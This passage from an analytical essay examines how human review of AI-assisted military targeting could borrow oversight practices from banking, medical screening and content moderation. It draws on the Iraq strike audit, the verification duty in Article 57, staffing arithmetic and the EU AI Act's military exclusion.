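The choice of places could explain part of the gap. All three areas were built up, whereas the official rate covers the whole country, presumably including strikes on open ground with few civilians nearby. Other choices made the estimate more conservative. The sample omitted western Mosul, where the toll may have been highest, and every strike after December 2016, when a rule change let more commanders call in aircraft. Gopal also said in an Airwars interview, *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), that the coalition had better informants in this region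 than in Anbar, a province further south. The choice of places cannot explain why the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 civilian deaths in the sample, including 21 caused by strikes within 50 metres of one recorded in its own log.

The investigation also gives a rough idea of how often vetting failed. ISIS fighters seem to have been close by in about a third of the strikes that killed civilians. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no ISIS target nearby. Those strikes were roughly one in ten of all the strikes in the sample. This figure leaves out strikes on misidentified buildings that were empty, and it may include strikes on places ISIS had used without leaving a trace.

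An audit of strikes is therefore possible, but the reporters Khan and Gopal needed many months for theirs and could start only after ISIS had lost the territory. A force that attacks from the air and never controls the territory would have to rely on satellite images, videos and witnesses it can reach remotely. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, the US air commander for the region, told them that finding the truth required both the view from above and conversations with people on the ground.

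An auditor also needs a complete list of strikes to draw a sample from. The coalition's log placed the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, but one of the coalition's videos showed a direct hit on the plant. Another showed a hit on the town's main bridge. A spokesman said that aircraft had hit several targets there within an hour and that the log listed only one. A random sample from such a log would miss some of the strikes that most need checking.

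### Opponents who hide and sites that change

Fraudsters, like fighters, change tactics to avoid detection, but a bank can learn about new tactics within weeks, when cardholders dispute payments. Targeting staff get no such steady correction. Their opponents live among civilians, whom the software must not select. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that many fighters wear no uniform and try not to display any reliable sign. Software then has to combine weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address, which displaced civilians may also show.

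A building can also change hands or purpose while its case waits for review, whereas a mammogram looks the same however long it sits in the queue. An informant in Qaiyara told Khan and Gopal that he had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees and sent the coalition its coordinates. By the time the coalition acted, ISIS had moved the mortar. Bombs hit a house nearby and killed a couple and three of their children.

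If a share s of sites changes use each year, the share of records out of date after y years is

1 − (1 − s)^y.

If 2% of records become wrong each year, 9.6% are wrong after five years, or 96 on a list of 1,000, even if every record was correct when an analyst wrote it. The record for the school at Minab had become wrong in this way. An organisation can give each record an expiry date, after which nobody may approve the target until an analyst has looked at a recent image. Software can enforce this rule simply by comparing dates. The rule would not have saved the family in Qaiyara, where the information was probably recent. A record of a mortar needs to expire much sooner than a record of a bunker, and someone has to look again just before the strike.

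### Results that stay secret

Banks keep their investigations secret too, but regulators and prosecutors can examine them, as they did at U.S. Bank. Secrecy keeps the public from checking the results, but inspectors with security clearance could judge a sample of approved targets again without publishing the files.

Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, call for independent oversight of this kind, covering both the software and the way people use it. They want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. No independent body has verified, for example, the Pentagon's report to Congress that new software for mapping a target's civilian surroundings, together with an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate that information by 97% in an Army exercise. The time saving also does not show whether staff found more schools or fewer. When cervical screeners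 sped up, they reported a smaller share of slides as abnormal. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, which developed the mapping software, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

### What delay costs

Holding a strike can do more harm than holding a payment, because it may let an enemy kill someone rather than inconvenience an honest customer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan. He says that restrictive rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

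Deptula blames those delays on policy, not on intelligence or technology. Some of the rules required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster vetting software would not remove such a rule, although better evidence might help staff meet it. His examples also cover only the losses from waiting. A commander must weigh those losses against the number of people a mistaken strike would kill, and the Iraqi sample suggests that official figures can greatly understate that number.

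Waiting also does more harm with some targets than with others. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions inside a town. He and his wingman held back because bombs would probably have killed civilians and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. If soldiers had been dying, the 15-minute wait would have done much more harm. Targeting staff could rank targets by how much harm a delay would do, as platforms rank posts by likely harm, and give short deadlines only to targets that need them.

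### Planned lists and fleeting targets

Most civilian practices need time, so the difference between planned and fleeting targets matters more than the difference between war and civilian life. Suppose a staff must vet 1,000 planned targets at 30 minutes each. The work takes 500 hours, so finishing in one 7-hour day would require 72 reviewers. Finishing in the 10 working days that the 2016 American manual allowed for routine vetting would require eight. A second independent reader for every target would raise those numbers to 143 and 15.

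The 30 minutes per site is an assumption. If confirming a site takes four hours, the list needs 572 reviewers for one day or 58 over 10 days. At either speed, spreading the work over 10 days cuts the staff needed to about a tenth, which is possible because fixed sites can be reviewed in advance. The planner should also allow for rechecking all 1,000 sites against fresh images on the day before the attack, which would take 12 people at five minutes per site.

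More review time does not help much if every reviewer studies the same inadequate evidence. Khan told Airwars that the strike on the Razzo houses was deliberate, meaning the coalition had planned it in advance. The coalition had classified the site internally as an ISIS headquarters, and a senior intelligence officer told her that such a target usually has to meet one of the highest thresholds. Gopal argued that drone footage without women and children in it was too little evidence. Khan had asked officers whether they allowed for many women under ISIS rarely leaving home, and they declined to go into much detail. A second analyst who watched the same footage with the same expectations would probably have agreed with the first.

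Fleeting targets leave far less time for review. In a 2026 article on The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Hiring more people does not extend the 90 seconds, but several people can check different things at once, so five of them can do seven and a half minutes of work in that time. One could look for civilians in the live video while another checks the location against the list of protected sites.

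The article proposes a second authority for strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, with a limit on the delay this may add. A team with 90 seconds has no time to arbitrate a disagreement, so it needs a default rule. Not striking unless both people agree is safer for civilians, but the team will lose some real targets.

Staff can also do much of the checking before a fleeting target appears. Palantir has built a check that searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals and other protected places. It always consults the global No Strike List, a catalogue of such sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the list can be out of date, so the check depends on how well people have maintained the list beforehand.

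### The duty to verify each target

The main legal rule on checking targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians or civilian property. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

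States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is mandatory when the civilian harm it would prevent outweighs the military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff or enemies who escape. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians applies regardless of military disadvantage.

In one of Wolf's examples, better selection criteria would halve the share of proposed targets that are wrong but delay the system's use. In a list of 1,000 targets, the change would remove 100 mistakes if two in 10 are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. The same delay might therefore be obligatory for the less accurate system but not for the more accurate one. This comparison requires measuring the error rate, so Wolf treats that measurement as a possible precaution in itself.

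He also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, including choices made long before a reviewer sees the case:

| Stage | What staff decide | How a civilian could become a target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups of people or objects they may lawfully attack | They misapply the law to a whole group |
| Method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort the cases | They choose a method that makes more mistakes than another |
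| Features | Which signs mark a target, and how many a case must show | Civilians show the same signs |
| Classification | Whether this person or object shows the signs | The software or the reviewer gets it wrong |
| Identification and location | Whether the person or object at this place is the one on the list | Someone else is carrying the tracked phone |

Careful work at one stage of target vetting can be undone at another. Suppose lawyers correctly establish that a factory is a military objective, but the commander orders the attack from so high that the pilot cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. Errors also accumulate across stages. If a list of people is 90% correct and the software that locates them is right 95% of the time, only about 86% of the attacks would reach the intended kind of person, assuming the errors are independent.

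Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace how software combined dozens of weak signs, especially under time pressure. The reviewer can instead ask whether the result looks plausible, or check something that the software did not use. Reviewers of the names Lavender flagged reportedly checked that the person was male, which added new information but removed few errors. A current photograph of a building, or a report from someone who had been inside, could remove many more.

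### Whether an average error rate can satisfy the duty

If a test finds that 90% of a system's proposed targets are correct, a commander could argue that this is good enough to attack all of them without checking each one. The law requires feasible checks, not certainty, which no method provides. Even a person in uniform is only very likely to be a soldier. Unaided analysts make mistakes too, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more. If it makes fewer, a commander who chooses it protects civilians, and only average error rates can show whether software makes fewer mistakes.

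Insisting on near-certainty also means missing more fighters. Wolf imagines a set of signs such that 99% of the people who show all of them are fighters, but only half of all fighters show them all. If the army accepts people who show 90% of the signs, it finds more fighters but wrongly selects more civilians. Commanders have to choose a threshold, as a bank does when it screens for fraud.

Article 57 concerns the particular objects that a force is about to attack. A list that is 90% correct therefore gives no reason to skip checking a current image if there is time and the image would show that the building is a school. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, stresses that commanders must take enough time to verify targets that software generates. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject using a single fixed level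 of certainty to decide when an attack is permitted. Their view would count against any rule that 90% is always enough or never enough.

Calculating how much analyst time it takes to remove each wrong target narrows the disagreement. Suppose a 30-minute check catches 60% of the wrong targets. Checking a list of 1,000 takes 500 hours. If 100 of the targets are wrong, the checks remove 60 of them, or one for about every eight hours of work. If only 10 are wrong, each removal takes 83 hours. A commander with two weeks to prepare would struggle to call either amount of time unfeasible when the alternative is to bomb the wrong building.

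A fast campaign does not rule out human review of every target either. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of 342 a day. Reviewing each target once would take 25 people a day at 30 minutes per review. At four hours, it would take 196, still fewer than the 228 people whose duties at U.S. Bank included investigating alerts. A large military could plan for these numbers, even though image analysts are scarcer than bank investigators and the first day had about three times the average number of targets.

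Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the legal standard, because it makes more precautions feasible. If software can compare old and new images of a site in seconds, a force that has that software has little excuse for attacking based on the old image alone.

An average error rate can therefore help commanders choose a method and decide how much checking it needs. Relying on it satisfies the duty for a particular target only when no further worthwhile check was feasible. That may be true of some fleeting targets, but rarely of a fixed site on a list that staff compiled weeks earlier. Even after a target passes the check, customary law requires a force to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, as Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus.

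### The AI Act leaves out military systems

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and logs for high-risk systems, but not for systems used only for military target vetting. Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company uses them. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, defence policy is subject to public international law, which is the more appropriate framework.

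The rule that two qualified people must verify a biometric match therefore does not protect someone picked out by an army's face-recognition software. The exclusion depends on how an organisation uses a system, so the same software would still come under the Act when a police force used it for its own work. Verfassungsblog warns that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw.

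Article 57 sets a demanding duty for targeting but does not specify a caseload, a reading time or what to record, so armed forces have to write those rules themselves. The Cove's article says that published Australian doctrine does not yet explain what standard a commander must meet when software has recommended the target.

### Changing the practices to fit

Seeded test cases are more dangerous in targeting than elsewhere, because a false target that slipped through could lead to a strike, while a false account on a platform's test list might lock someone out. Staff could insert test files only at the vetting stage, in a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. The files need known answers, which field investigations can supply. For example, staff could use the records that led to the Razzo strike to test whether today's analysts would still accept a family home as a headquarters.

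Sampling cases below the machine's threshold loses much of its purpose in targeting. In screening or fraud work, these samples reveal harm that the machine has missed. In targeting, they mostly reveal missed enemy targets, which matters militarily but does not protect civilians. Staff would also have to investigate many people and buildings that nothing had marked as suspicious. Sampling old records on the target list would be more useful, because an analyst could learn how many are out of date before anyone attacks those targets.

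Audits can estimate the error rate of a planned target list, but they cannot replace a check on each target. If inspectors re-examine 300 of 1,000 targets at random and find no mistakes, up to eight of the remaining 700 could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. Eight wrong removals would be a good result for a content platform, but eight wrong targets might be people's homes.

Record keeping needs the least adaptation. The Cove's article suggests that each strike record should name the model, its confidence, the evidence staff used to verify the target, and any doubt about the training data. Units would pass these records up for a wider review. A record should also give the date of the newest evidence, which would have exposed the problem at Minab. It should name the people who set the pace as well as the person who approved the strike.

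Someone also has to act on the errors found in the records. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to suspending the AI system in similar missions until an independent review has examined its data and the approval process. Software companies similarly stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. A suspension could slow urgent operations and remove any protection the software gives, and an opponent might try to trigger one with false reports. These drawbacks would be much smaller if suspensions applied only to planned strikes, where slower methods are available.

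| Civilian practice | Planned targets | Fleeting targets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing limit | Carries over | Needs change | The capacity formula holds for a list. For fleeting targets, staffing must match the busiest minutes, and extra people help only if they work in parallel |
| Pace limit | Carries over | Needs change | Planners can cap targets per reviewer. When events set the deadline, the remedy is to decline strikes that nobody has had time to check |
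| Double reading | Needs change | Needs change | The second reader needs different evidence, and both must approve. Fleeting targets leave no time for arbitration |
| Judgement before score | Carries over | Usually fails | An analyst can assess a file before seeing the software's answer, but with a fleeting target the software's alert is often what starts the review |
| Seeded cases | Needs change | Exercises only | A test target must never reach a weapon, and the known answers must come from sites that someone has visited |
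| Below-threshold samples | Needs change | Fails | They find missed enemies rather than endangered civilians. Sampling old records on the target list is more useful |
| Audits | Needs change | Needs change | Inspectors need clearance, a complete strike log and evidence from the ground, and an average cannot clear an individual target |
| Appeals | Fails before a strike | Fails before a strike | The person does not know about the decision. A claims office can correct records and reveal mistakes afterwards |
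| Records | Carries over | Carries over | Software can log most entries without slowing anyone, but each record must also give the age of the evidence |
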